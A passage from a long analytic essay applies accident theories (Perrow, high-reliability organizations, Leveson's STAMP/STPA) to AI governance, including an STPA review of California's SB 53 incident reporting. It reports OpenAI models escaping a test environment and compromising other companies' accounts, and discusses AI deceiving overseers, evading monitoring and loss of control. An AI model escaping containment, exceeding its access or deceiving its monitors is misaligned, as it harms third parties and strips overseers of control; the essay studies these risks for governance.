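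The remaining lesson is that ignoring bad news can be dangerous. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found in a stress test that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, and responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and collapsed in a run by depositors. At Meta, the chief operating officer named her conference room "Only Good News". Frances Haugen, a former employee, testified that the company ignored its own researchers' findings about Instagram's effects on teenage girls.

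These cases were all chosen because they ended badly, so their selection bias is the opposite of the Berkeley group's. Many companies rush and reward growth without having a disaster. The cases do show how a warning inside an organization can have no effect, which is hard to learn from successes.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

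The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The carrier's rule is only partly useful here because it protects a sailor who stops a flight openly and is not accused of leaking anything. A company that trains frontier models has secrets, some of them dangerous in the wrong hands, and must be able to enforce rules about them. But safety concerns often involve these secrets, so a confidentiality rule can also prevent justified warnings. To judge between the two accounts, an outsider would need to know what the researchers told METR, what the policy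 said at the time, and whether OpenAI had tolerated similar conduct by others.

Even if OpenAI is right about the facts, its other employees may have learned to say less. Aviation and medicine deal with this through protected reporting systems that let people report hazards without risking their careers. A similar system for AI could define what a researcher may tell an evaluator, so that both sides would know the rule before a dispute began.

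### What this means for a regulator

The five traits convert easily into duties on a single company, because the Berkeley group studied single organizations, and in fact only parts of them. A law can require a developer to record near misses, rehearse emergencies, give a named person the power to stop a release, and protect employees who object. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI even asks developers to promote a healthy risk culture. None of these duties requires a new agency, and a company can comply without waiting for its competitors. (The fit does not show that any drafter had read Weick.)

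Roberts writes that by studying parts of organizations, the group may have solved the wrong problem precisely, and that researchers still know too little about how organizations contribute to one another's failures. A developer, a cloud provider and a hospital could each have all five traits and still miss a hazard that arises from their interaction.

The conditions that support high reliability are much harder to write into a legal duty. A company cannot provide its own outside oversight, and if it slows down to create slack, it may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. To secure these conditions, a regulator would need experts who can notice a decline in safety early, and the power to make every competitor leave the same margin for testing and training.

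A regulator would also have to send inspectors inside AI developers. Rochlin and colleagues found that aircraft carrier manuals recorded past errors but said little about how to make the whole ship work. Much of what kept the ship safe was never written down, and they called the ship in operation the only reliable "manual". A developer's safety plan is the equivalent of the written manuals. To learn whether engineers can stop a release in practice, an inspector would have to interview them and find out what happened to the last one who tried.

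## Accidents as failures of control: STAMP and STPA

Perrow attributed accidents to the structure of a technology, while the Berkeley group credited safety to the habits of the people running it. With STAMP, Leveson instead asks what should have kept the system within safe limits and why it didn't. The answer may involve a sensor, a manager or a legislature, all of which STAMP describes in the same terms.

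### One crash, seven explanations

In 1995 an American Airlines jet was nearing Cali, Colombia. The pilots asked for clearance to fly the Rozo approach, and one of them typed R into the flight computer. R stood for the Rozo radio beacon on the approach chart, but in the computer it stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, so the plane turned toward the mountains and crashed.

Nobody disputes these events. But Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, lists seven ways to explain how the first led to the second:

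- The captain entered the beacon without the usual check by the other pilot.
- The crew changed course without verifying where the new course led.
- The chart and the computer used different codes for the same beacon.
- The computer gave no sign that the beacon it had selected was not the closest one.
- The airline had not warned its pilots about duplicate codes.
- The company that supplied the charts and the navigation data had not told airlines how the two differed.
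- No single international standard covered navigation databases.

Older accident models describe a chain of events, and engineers who use them try to remove a link or add a barrier. Leveson objects that a chain has no natural beginning. Investigators can always go back another step, and each possible starting point fully explains the sequence, so their choice may depend more on the investigator than on the accident. They often stop when they reach someone to blame. Most of the reports she studied on software-related aerospace accidents stopped at the operators.

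### Constraints and control loops

STAMP replaces the chain of events with the *safety constraint*, a limit that the system must stay within to avoid a hazard. Aircraft, for example, must keep a minimum distance from one another and from the ground. An accident happens when the controls that should enforce a constraint are missing, badly designed or not working.

Controls operate in loops. A *controller*, which can be a person, a program or an organization, acts on a *controlled process*. What it does is a *control action*, and the information that comes back is *feedback*. The controller chooses its next action using its *process model*, meaning its beliefs about the state of the process and how the process will respond. Dobbe gives four conditions for control:

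1. The controller has a goal, including the constraints it must enforce.
2. It can affect the process.
3. It can find out what state the process is in.
4. It has a model of the process.

At Cali, the pilots had the right goal and could steer the plane. Their model was wrong because the chart used R for Rozo, and the computer didn't give them the feedback that might have corrected the model. Leveson thinks many accidents come from this kind of mismatch between a controller's model and the real process.

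Dobbe finds all four conditions missing in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. A risk classification system that used illegitimate inputs informed decisions about families. The system did not represent how a false accusation would affect them and had no safeguard against making one.

Thinking in constraints also changes what an investigation produces. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla emphasized that drivers must stay engaged. Federal investigators acknowledged the human errors but also criticized a design that let drivers disengage for long periods. Dobbe turns their findings into two constraints: the car must prevent prolonged inattention, and its vision system must either detect a crossing truck or operate only where missing one is not dangerous.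 Someone must then be responsible for enforcing each constraint.

### The regulator is inside the system

Every controller also answers to another controller. Pilots follow the airline's procedures, the airline follows the aviation regulator's rules, and the regulator acts under laws that a legislature passed. Leveson calls this hierarchy the *safety control structure*. Laws, regulations, company policies, work instructions and commands to the machine pass down it, while incident reports, audits, complaints and sensor readings pass up. Analysts usually draw one branch for developing the technology and another for operating it. (Two AI safety researchers, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, later adapted Leveson's diagram for AI.)

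In STAMP, the regulator is part of the system under analysis, and a statute is a control action that can be unsafe. A regulator can therefore go wrong in the same ways as the pilots at Cali. An agency can have a false picture of the industry, hear about a problem too late, or lack the power to do anything about it.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen with AI. Governments may set no constraint because the technology moves faster than they do, or because they can't agree on one. They may set one too vague to apply. They may also relax a good constraint after a few years without accidents, mistaking luck for proof that it was unnecessary.

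Controls can also weaken without anyone deciding to weaken them. Before the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, Union Carbide and its Indian subsidiary had eliminated refrigeration, postponed maintenance and cut staff to save money. A worker then left out a disk that was required during the washing of a pipe. Leveson argues that something else would have set off the accident if the worker had remembered the disk, and notes that a similar leak had occurred the year before. A regulator that checks a plant only when it opens will miss this kind of decline. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits of the controls themselves, and a review whenever someone changes the system.

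### The four steps of STPA

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a procedure for finding such weaknesses before an accident. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes its steps and applies them to an automatic insulin pump whose dosing algorithm learns from experience. A simplified version follows.

1. *Name the losses and hazards, and draw the boundary.* The losses include the patient's death or injury, and also loss of comfort and autonomy. One hazard is blood sugar outside the safe range. The boundary should enclose the things that somebody in the analysis can control.
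2. *Draw the control structure.* The algorithm chooses a dose, the pump delivers it, and a sensor reports the patient's blood sugar. Researchers and developers, who decide how the algorithm learns, are higher up.
3. *Find the unsafe control actions.* The analyst takes each action in the diagram and asks when it would lead to a hazard.
4. *Find the causes.* For each unsafe action, the analyst looks around the loop for reasons it might happen, such as a missing signal or a wrong belief, and writes a requirement to prevent it.

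In the third step, an action can become unsafe in four ways:

- *It is not given.* Blood sugar is high and the pump delivers nothing.
- *It is given wrongly.* The pump delivers insulin when blood sugar is already low.
- *It is mistimed.* The dose comes too long after the meal.
- *It has the wrong duration.* The pump goes on delivering after blood sugar is back to normal, or stops too soon.

The pump could do any of these without a broken part. The analyst also doesn't need to estimate a probability, which is useful for a new technology that has no accident record. But the procedure doesn't show which of the many problems it finds are the most likely.

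### A worked example: reporting incidents under SB 53

The same steps work on a legal duty. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which became the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to report certain incidents. The analysis below is an illustration based on the text the governor signed in September 2025. A proper analysis would involve the people who write and read the reports.

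A frontier developer must report a *critical safety incident* to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which can be a police force or another public safety agency. The statute recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

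- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm. The statute defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model does one of several listed things, such as evading its developer's control.
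- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behavior don't count.

The report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. It can pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The public has no right to see them under the state's records law. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal for submitting reports.

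The losses are death, injury and serious damage to property, including other organizations' computer systems. The first hazard is that a model is doing something dangerous while nobody with the power to protect the public knows about it. The second is that one developer has discovered a dangerous flaw while others unknowingly run systems with the same flaw. The system boundary includes the developers, Cal OES, the other authorities and the Legislature.

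In this control loop, the Legislature sets the definitions and deadlines. Cal OES learns about the industry from incident reports and from confidential summaries in which large developers assess the risks of using their models internally. Each developer watches its models through logs and monitoring, and can restrict them or shut them down. An incident report gives the state feedback, but filing it is also an action the developer takes or fails to take, so analysts can examine it in STPA's third step like any other action.

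*Unsafe control actions and causes.*

| Action | How it becomes unsafe | Possible cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer reports an incident | Not given: a model breaks into other companies' systems and the state hears nothing | Nobody was hurt, so the event does not meet the definition |
| Developer sends the 24-hour alert | Given wrongly: it goes to an agency that cannot act on it | The developer has to judge which authority is appropriate, and may be mistaken |
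| Developer reports an incident | Mistimed: the report meets the 15-day limit but arrives months after the incident began | The clock starts at discovery, and the rule sets no time limit for noticing |
| Developer keeps Cal OES informed | Wrong duration: information stops after the first report while the incident continues | The developer may amend its report but does not have to |
| Cal OES passes on a warning | Not given: other developers keep running systems with the same flaw | The statute does not list developers among those who may receive reports |

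The first of these happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, an incident that KQED reported fell outside the law's reporting duty. The models also compromised four accounts at four other companies, according to Reuters reporting published by Calcalist.

The gap resulted from a deliberate change to the bill. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for lawmakers shortly before the bill passed, lists changes made to meet opponents' concerns, including one that limited some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, has since called the lack of coverage a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law but in August asked California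 to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

The 24-hour deadline has the same weakness, which is easier to overlook. It applies only to a critical safety incident, and three of the four kinds require that harm has already occurred. Suppose a model has escaped and seems likely to injure someone tomorrow. Unless it also deceived its developer in the way the fourth category describes, neither deadline applies. (The chapter of the law that protects whistleblowers uses a wider definition, which includes property damage from stolen weights.)

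The third row matters because discovery can be slow. One critic quoted in the Reuters report was worried by signs that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had noticed its incidents as they happened, and OpenAI has had to reconstruct events from old logs. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they identify incidents. But each developer writes its own framework, so the speed of detection depends on what it has promised.

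Dobbe's four conditions show a larger gap. Cal OES gets some feedback, but the reporting rule gives it hardly any way to affect the process. It cannot demand a developer's logs, send an investigator or order a pause. The attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to report. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version. This penalty enforces the duty to report but doesn't require any response to the report. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold has the same duty but doesn't face the penalty.

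The Legislature's feedback is also incomplete. Starting on 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature an annual anonymized summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The summary need not include events outside the definition of a critical safety incident, so the first one could leave out the best-known AI incident of 2026. A separate provision requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend annual updates to the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", but doesn't mention the definition of a critical safety incident.

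The fourth step produces requirements, which here would include near-miss reports, updates until an incident is over, a time limit for detection, a way to warn other developers, and some power for Cal OES to ask questions and act on the answers. A wide definition of a near miss could make serious reports hard to find among trivial ones, which would be an unsafe control action of the second type. A wider duty to report would also require more staff to read the reports.

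None of this proves that STPA finds problems other methods miss, because lawmakers knew about the narrow definition when they voted, and anyone doing the analysis after July 2026 already knows where to look for problems.

### Trials on AI systems

Rismani and colleagues tried the method on the insulin pump, an early warning system for sepsis in premature babies that used a simple statistical model, and the use of image generators to draw storyboards. For the pump, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months. For the image generators, she interviewed eight people and ran a workshop with fifteen. The team drew nine control diagrams and wrote up what it learned as a guideline called PHASE.

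They found that the third step needed little change, but other parts did. The list of losses had to include harms such as loss of privacy or creativity. Some components also changed roles. The sepsis alarm is an aid if doctors can ignore it, but it effectively controls them if the hospital requires them to act on it. The team also identified a cause that ordinary STPA doesn't usually consider. Retraining or wider use can change what a system can do faster than anyone updates the safeguards.

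The sepsis case best shows what the method can add. An audit of the alarm's accuracy might find nothing wrong, yet a baby could still die because a doctor trusted the alarm too much or misread it. The evidence is limited, though, because the lead author both wrote the guideline and carried out the analyses. They checked the hazards against the literature and with experts, but no second team analysed the same systems with a different method. The trial therefore shows that people can apply STPA to AI, but not how much more it finds than other methods.

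Barrett and colleagues applied STPA to loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. They considered the simplest arrangement, a human controller overseeing a process that contains an AI, and listed possible causes around the control loop. The human may be too slow, or may know that a shutdown is necessary but refuse because the organization depends on the system. The human's process model may be wrong because the AI behaved well in testing but pursues other goals in use. Barrett and colleagues expect mistimed actions and actions of the wrong duration to be especially hard to prevent because an AI can work much faster than the person in charge.

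They found the table straightforward to use, but they tested it themselves, on an invented case of an intelligence agency that uses AI to look for bomb threats in chat messages. They did not compare it with other methods. They also left out systems of several interacting AIs and the layers of management and regulation above the human controller, so the table is more useful to an operator than to a legislature.

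*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial closest to regulation, a study of a Dutch city's public register of the algorithms it uses. The researchers chose the entry for Avola, a program that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. Avola applies written legal rules and does not learn from data. Eight people from the city, the municipal ombudsman's office and two civil society organizations took part. Six of them marked up a map of the system, and the researchers used the results for an STPA.

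The map extended beyond the software. City staff added the officials who had commissioned Avola and the political bodies above them, up to the national parliament. Civil society staff added routes for complaints and asked what happened to incident reports. From this the researchers worked out how an error might persist. A caseworker accepts a wrong recommendation, the citizen complains, and the city handles the complaint as a single case. Because nobody adds up the complaints, the pattern goes unnoticed and nobody asks the developer for a correction.

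This study does make a comparison, since the researchers identified hazards that the register alone did not reveal. But they also had interviews and internal documents, which may have helped as much as STPA did. The scenarios are also hypothetical, and the researchers found no evidence of rights violations in the documents they read.

### Objections to the method

STPA takes time and skill. Leveson says in *Engineering a Safer World* that her approach is cheaper, easier and more effective than the alternatives, but she invented it and is reporting her own experience. Rismani and colleagues list the expertise and time it requires among its limitations, and doubt that companies will adopt it unless they already value safety enough to pay for it. Eight months of meetings is also a long time in an industry that may replace a model before the analysis is finished.

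The result depends on where the analyst draws the boundary. If the analysis of SB 53 had covered only one developer and Cal OES, it would have missed the lack of a warning to other developers. Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts with different backgrounds compare their lists. The Dutch study supports this, because each group added different things to the map. It also shows a limit, because the ombudsman's staff added very little. They were interested in how a citizen experiences a decision, and one of them called the systems view "a completely different way of thinking". A diagram of orders and feedback can show little of that experience, or of cooperation between people who don't control each other.

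A difficulty more specific to AI is that nobody writes a full specification for a learned model, whereas the designers of the Mars lander could at least compare its software with a document. Developers told Rismani and colleagues that they had little insight into or control over what their models had learned. An image generator also has too many possible uses to list, so the team analyzed only one, producing a storyboard. This is a reasonable way to study a product, but it helps less with a general-purpose model, whose developer would have to choose a few uses out of thousands.

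A defender can answer that STPA doesn't require anyone to understand the inside of a component. The analyst can assume that the model will sometimes behave badly and put controls around it, such as limits on what it can access. I think this is the right approach for many systems, but it works only if the outer controls act in time and the model can't mislead them. Barrett and colleagues are most worried about these two conditions.

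Finally, a finished analysis can give people too much confidence. Barrett and colleagues say that no technique can guarantee a complete list of hazards. Paperwork can also reassure the public without informing it. The Dutch register stated, with a simple "yes", that the city had carried out a fundamental rights assessment of Avola. The assessment's answer to a question about error rates was that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them, though nobody had measured them. An STPA could offer the same empty reassurance if a regulator asked only whether the developer had done one.

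### Do controls add risk?

Leveson accepts Perrow's complaint about added safeguards when the safeguard is redundancy. NASA once flew an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, in case one had a fault. All the software problems found in flight testing came from the system that managed the two versions, which was more complex than the control software itself.

But redundancy is only one form of control. Leveson adopts Perrow's idea of the system accident and explains it as inadequate control over how components interact. The remedy is then to reduce or eliminate the dangerous interactions. On the Mars Polar Lander, a small addition to the software to erase any touchdown signal recorded before the engine cutoff became active would have removed the interaction that probably destroyed the spacecraft.

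This answers the claim that controls *must* add risk, but it doesn't show that a particular control is harmless. The zirconium sheet that blocked the coolant in the Fermi reactor had been installed as a precaution. Analysts can use STPA to look for such side effects, but in Perrow's view nobody can find them all. Leveson nearly concedes this when she writes that engineers are attempting to build systems "beyond our ability to intellectually manage".

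Perrow thought the danger was inherent in some technologies, but on Leveson's account the risk is high until the science catches up. She compares modern systems to the high-pressure steam engines of the early nineteenth century, whose boilers often exploded. Added safety devices failed to help because engineers did not understand what went on inside a boiler. They understood this after the middle of the century, and accidents fell rapidly.

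Barrett and colleagues suggest that if an advanced AI were uncontrollable, trying to draw its control structure could help designers see this and conclude that they should not build it. In that case, Leveson's method would lead designers to what Perrow recommends.

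## How AI safety taxonomies and textbooks took up these theories

AI safety researchers were citing Perrow and the Berkeley group by 2020. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, suggests that HRO theory might one day yield quantitative principles for handing tasks over to AI systems. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, went much further. Between 2022 and 2024, Hendrycks wrote or co-wrote a research guide, a survey of catastrophic risks and a textbook that all draw on safety engineering. The Center also supported licensing in 2023, and its action fund had a part in SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models, so the theories may have reached legislation through these texts.

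### A guide for researchers

Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) for people who run experiments on AI models. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. They cite Leveson for the idea that safety emerges from a whole sociotechnical system, Perrow for loose coupling, and Perrow and La Porte for the point that fixing known failures one at a time is not enough.

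Leveson objects to tracing an accident to a single root cause, and Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that a researcher need not show that a project prevents a particular failure, because the project may improve a "systemic factor" instead. Their factors include safety culture, the cost of safety features, the resources of safety teams, the judgment of leaders, and competition. They mention regulation last, in a single sentence that also covers social pressure. Their running example is anomaly detection, meaning software that flags unusual inputs or behavior. It can trigger a fail-safe, but it can also reduce false alarms for operators and make inspections cheaper.

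The guide contains a diagram adapted from *Engineering a Safer World*. Leveson's original has a development side and an operating side, both headed by the legislature. Hendrycks and Mazeika caption their version a simplified "operational control structure", which corresponds to the operating side. Their list of factors covers most levels of that side, from regulation through company leaders and safety teams to operators and maintenance. A diagram of operation alone leaves out training and testing, and OpenAI's models broke out during a test. The omission is odd because the guide also cites a 1984 Pentagon report on system safety for the estimate that about 75 percent of safety-critical decisions are made early in a system's development.

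Hendrycks and Mazeika also sort risks into three scopes:

- *AI system risks* concern whether an individual system can operate safely. Examples are attacks, unusual situations and abilities that emerge without warning.
- *Operational risks* concern whether an organization can run the system safely. Examples are alarm fatigue, theft of the model, a weak safety culture and competitive pressure.
- *Institutional and societal risks* concern whether society, and the institutions that decisively affect AI, act in an informed and prudent way. An arms race is one example.

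Hendrycks and Mazeika credit these categories to the Pentagon's 2001 defense review and to an earlier paper that Hendrycks co-wrote. The categories resemble the levels of a control structure, but they lack the orders and feedback that connect the levels in Leveson's scheme. For example, competitive pressure appears under operational risks, although no single organization can remove it. An analyst using STAMP would ask who above the company should have limited that pressure.

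Hendrycks and Mazeika changed two other ideas they borrowed. They define a hazard as "a source of danger with the potential to harm" and cite Leveson, although Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the system, not a thing in it. They also measure reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability *p* has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 90 percent gives one nine and 99.99 percent gives four. They write that adding nines lets engineers "approach ideal safety".

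This equates reliability with safety, although the Mars lander's software could have been reliable to any number of nines and still shut the engines off too early. The measure misleads when success only means that a model passed its tests. It is easier to defend when success means no catastrophe happens, which is how they use it for existential risk. If catastrophes arrive at a constant average rate, the expected wait for one is 1 divided by that rate, so one more nine makes the wait ten times longer.

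The guide's remedies are for researchers. It offers a worksheet for assessing how a paper bears on existential risk, and advises authors to measure whether a safety method also makes models more capable in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika hope that by the time a crisis comes, methods such as anomaly detection will be simple and reliable enough for governments to put into regulation.

### Accidents in one chapter, competition in another

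*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), written for the general public, describes four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, an AI race in which competition leads companies and countries to cut corners, organizational risks (mainly accidents), and rogue AIs that pursue goals against human interests. It covers the safety theories under organizational risks.

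Hendrycks and colleagues explain complexity when they discuss Perrow, but not tight coupling, although they later list loose coupling as a design principle. Perrow went on to ask which technologies society should give up, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that organizations should keep accidents from growing into catastrophes. They adopt the HRO researchers' advice to stay preoccupied with failure and rehearse for surprises, and warn that AI will need more than this.

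The 2023 taxonomy separates accidents from competition on the grounds that disasters happen without rivals. Its cases include Challenger, Chernobyl and a 1979 leak of anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people. No competitor was about to overtake the Soviet laboratory, but NASA was trying to keep up its pace of launches, as the taxonomy itself notes, and the Chernobyl test ran late because of production quotas. In STAMP, such pressure passes down the same hierarchy as safety rules, whether it starts with a rival, a ministry or a budget. The taxonomy instead treats competition as a separate source of risk with its own remedies.

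The table sorts those remedies by who could put them into effect.

| Source of risk | A company can adopt it alone | It needs a public body |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organizational risks | Outside teams that attack the model to find flaws; staged release; review of research before publication; incident response plans; a chief risk officer and internal auditors; formal review of major decisions; safe design principles; strong information security; at least 30 percent of research scientists working on safety | Affirmative evidence of safety before training or deployment |
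| AI race | Human oversight of important decisions; AI for cyberdefense | Safety regulation; mandatory documentation of training data; international agreements; public control of general-purpose AI |

Some of these measures could be assigned to either companies or governments. A company can document its data voluntarily, and only governments can keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, the case of human oversight that most worries Hendrycks and colleagues. Evidence of safety is the one remedy for organizational risks that clearly calls for an outsider, since otherwise the company would be evaluating itself. If an agency evaluated the evidence, this would come close to licensing, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't name an agency.

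The overview recommends that regulators have independent staff, so that they don't depend on large companies for expertise, and suggests that governments may eventually need to develop advanced AI together, as they do particle physics at CERN. But it presents these proposals as responses to competition. Perrow and the Berkeley group had reasons for wanting outside bodies that would apply even to a monopoly. The overview's chapter on organizations doesn't use those reasons, so a reader could easily conclude that preventing accidents is a job for managers.

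Hendrycks and colleagues recognize that a company can adopt their measures without becoming safer. They illustrate this with an invented story about a chief risk officer whom an AI company "hired only to comply with regulation". The officer objects to two new models, but the other executives overrule both objections. The officer resigns but says nothing in public because of a non-disparagement agreement. Terrorists later use the company's newest model to steal nuclear and biological secrets.

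### The textbook

*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) devotes much of a chapter to these theories. It starts with older tools such as the Swiss cheese model, in which each defense is a slice with holes and an accident is a path through the holes in every slice. Hendrycks explains that safety engineers now largely consider these tools too simple, and uses the Mars Polar Lander to show why. The chapter then covers normal accident theory, the five HRO traits and many of the criticisms that Leveson and her coauthors made of HRO research. It also presents a model by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, who divided a system into six levels: government, regulators, the company, management, frontline workers and the work itself.

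The Swiss cheese model is still common. Hendrycks describes three layers of protection: training a model to refuse harmful requests, giving it an "artificial conscience", and having other AI systems watch it. If each layer stops 90 percent of what reaches it, one dangerous action in a thousand should get past all three. But all three layers rely on AI and may have the same blind spots, so Perrow's warning about shared causes applies. Kroll and colleagues similarly object that the Swiss cheese model assumes failures are random.

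The chapter is strongest on indirect causes. An event planner whose guests keep spilling drinks can ask the clumsy ones to be careful, but renting a bigger room or inviting fewer people works better because crowding is the problem. Similarly, Hendrycks suggests that limiting the number of autonomous weapons may do more good than adding safeguards to each. Such a limit is close to what Perrow meant by restricting a technology, and no single developer's safety plan could achieve it.

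Elsewhere the book understates Perrow's position. Hendrycks writes that normal accident theory implies that "the focus should be on managing and mitigating the risks", whereas Perrow wanted to close the nuclear plants. The book's layout also follows the 2023 taxonomy. The introduction pairs organizational risks with the safety engineering chapter, the AI race with a chapter on game theory, and malicious use with the chapter on governance. Hendrycks calls the pairing imperfect, and the safety engineering chapter does mention regulation. But it presents Perrow and the Berkeley group as guides to "creating safer organizations", and the book covers liability, public ownership and treaties four chapters later.

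The safety engineering reading list on the book's website includes Leveson and Perrow as well as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a company safety protocol. Hendrycks evidently regards such a protocol as part of safety engineering. The list doesn't show that Anthropic got the idea from either author.

### Dobbe's seven lessons

Kroll and colleagues accuse Hendrycks, among others, of treating AI as so new that safety has to be reinvented. They cite a 2021 paper, but the charge hardly fits the later work, which calls the old concepts "time-tested". Their objection to how AI safety researchers use those concepts is stronger, and on this point they belong to a group that read the same books as those researchers but drew different conclusions.

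In 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe argued that the technical parts of an AI system alone cannot explain its accidents. Dobbe retells their example of software that predicts crime. Developers can adjust the model until it is fair by some chosen measure. But if the police already patrol certain neighborhoods too heavily, they will keep making more arrests there, and those arrests become data for the next model, so developers cannot break the loop by improving the model.

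Two years later Dobbe applied seven of Leveson's lessons to AI. In short:

1. High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.
2. Accidents involve the whole sociotechnical system, and a chain of events cannot describe them adequately.
3. Probabilities may not be the best way to understand or communicate risk.
4. Operator error is a product of the operator's environment.
5. Reliable software is not necessarily safe.
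6. Systems drift toward higher risk unless someone prevents it.
7. Blame is an enemy of safety.

The third lesson applies to how developers train models. Training adjusts a model to improve a single score, which combines many different dangerous situations that no one has written down. Dobbe advises assuming that the model will fail and examining the fail-safes around it.

The fourth lesson casts doubt on human oversight, which Hendrycks and colleagues recommend for important decisions. When the European Commission proposed something similar in 2021, critics cited by Dobbe warned that the human might become a rubber stamp and then take the blame for failures that no operator could have prevented. Dobbe also includes regulators in the analysis. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the chapter lists conflicts of interest between Boeing and the authorities, and Boeing's influence over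 its own oversight, among the factors behind the company's accidents.

### "Stuck in technical terms"

After the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, the governments that had attended commissioned a regular review of the science, the *International AI Safety Report*. Its first full edition, by 96 experts, came out in January 2025. A week later, Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, replied that it framed safety too narrowly. The argument goes roughly like this:

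1. Safety is a property of a whole system in its surroundings, including the people and institutions in it.
2. The usual technical methods, such as fine-tuning a model or filtering its outputs, act on one component and can make it more reliable.
3. Reliability is not safety. A highly accurate face recognition system is more dangerous in the hands of someone who wants to persecute a minority. An unreliable weather model does little harm in aviation, because pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes.
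4. Engineers therefore have to set safety goals for a particular use and work back from them to requirements for the model.
5. A general-purpose model has no particular use, and nobody fully understands how it works inside.

Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron.

The experts' definitions partly supported Dobbe's criticism. They defined the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs", and their definition of a system covered models, filters and interfaces but not people. But they also correctly described system safety as the use of engineering and management principles to control hazards throughout a system's life, and said that general-purpose AI needed it. Dobbe welcomes this but notes that the executive summary omits it.

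The first four steps are standard in Leveson's work, but they don't fully support the conclusion. If safety depends on the setting, a developer cannot certify a general-purpose model as safe everywhere, but a hospital might still use one safely for a task it has analyzed. Dobbe's practical advice is to use a simpler model built for the purpose in many safety-critical settings, which is more moderate than the slogan.

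### Dangers that travel with the model

Defenders of technical work can reply that some dangers are present wherever a model is used. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2023 that malicious use, races and accidents are problems for many technologies, while rogue AI is unique to AI and "a more technical problem". A model that can deceive the people overseeing it has that ability in a bank as much as in a hospital. If someone steals a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, the thief decides where it is used.

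Safety engineering supports this reply better than Dobbe's slogan suggests. Engineers call the toxic material in a chemical plant an inherent hazard. Leveson and colleagues themselves write that plants making toxic chemicals are "inherently more dangerous than those manufacturing teddy bears or bonbons". They also argue that eliminating a hazard is usually more effective and cheaper than adding protection against it. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz, whom Hendrycks and Mazeika cite, made the same point in the title "What you don't have, can't leak". By that reasoning, removing knowledge of weapons from a model before release is sound system safety, even though it changes only one component.

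One case from the 2023 overview partly supports both sides. Researchers changed a drug-design AI system to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it, and within six hours it had produced 40,000 candidates for chemical weapons. The danger was already in the system, which supports the technical view. But people had to make the change, and someone would still have to make the chemicals, so controls outside the model matter too. Kroll and colleagues add that calling a large model a single component hides the many parts, inputs and human choices that went into it.

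The reply refutes the view that work on models is irrelevant, but it doesn't show that such work is enough. Both the models' skill and the lowered safeguards contributed to the escape at OpenAI. The remaining dispute is mostly about who should act. If the danger comes from the model, the developer is the natural party to regulate, which is a reasonable argument for the kind of law California passed. If it comes from how the model is used, most of the duties belong to hospitals, police forces and the agencies that supervise them.

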